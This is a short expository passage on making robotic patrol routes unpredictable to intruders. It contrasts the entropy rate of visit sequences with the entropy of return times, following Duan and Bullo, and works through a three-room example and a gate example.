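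But Duan and Bullo point out that an intruder can learn a fixed route and strike just after the robot leaves. To make the robot less predictable, a designer can reward the entropy rate of its sequence of visits. In the example with three rooms, a fixed order and a random choice at each step both give every room a third of the time. The entropy rate is 0 for the fixed order and 1.10 per step for the random choice, using natural logarithms. The random patrol is harder to predict, but it leaves any given room unvisited for ten steps in a row about 1.7% of the time, while the fixed patrol returns to each room every three steps.

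A robot's route can have a high entropy rate even when the timing of its visits to one place is predictable. Suppose a robot returns to a gate every second step and visits one of ten other places at random in between. An intruder at the gate knows exactly when it will be back. For this situation, Duan and Bullo recommend measuring the entropy of the time between visits, which is zero at the gate.
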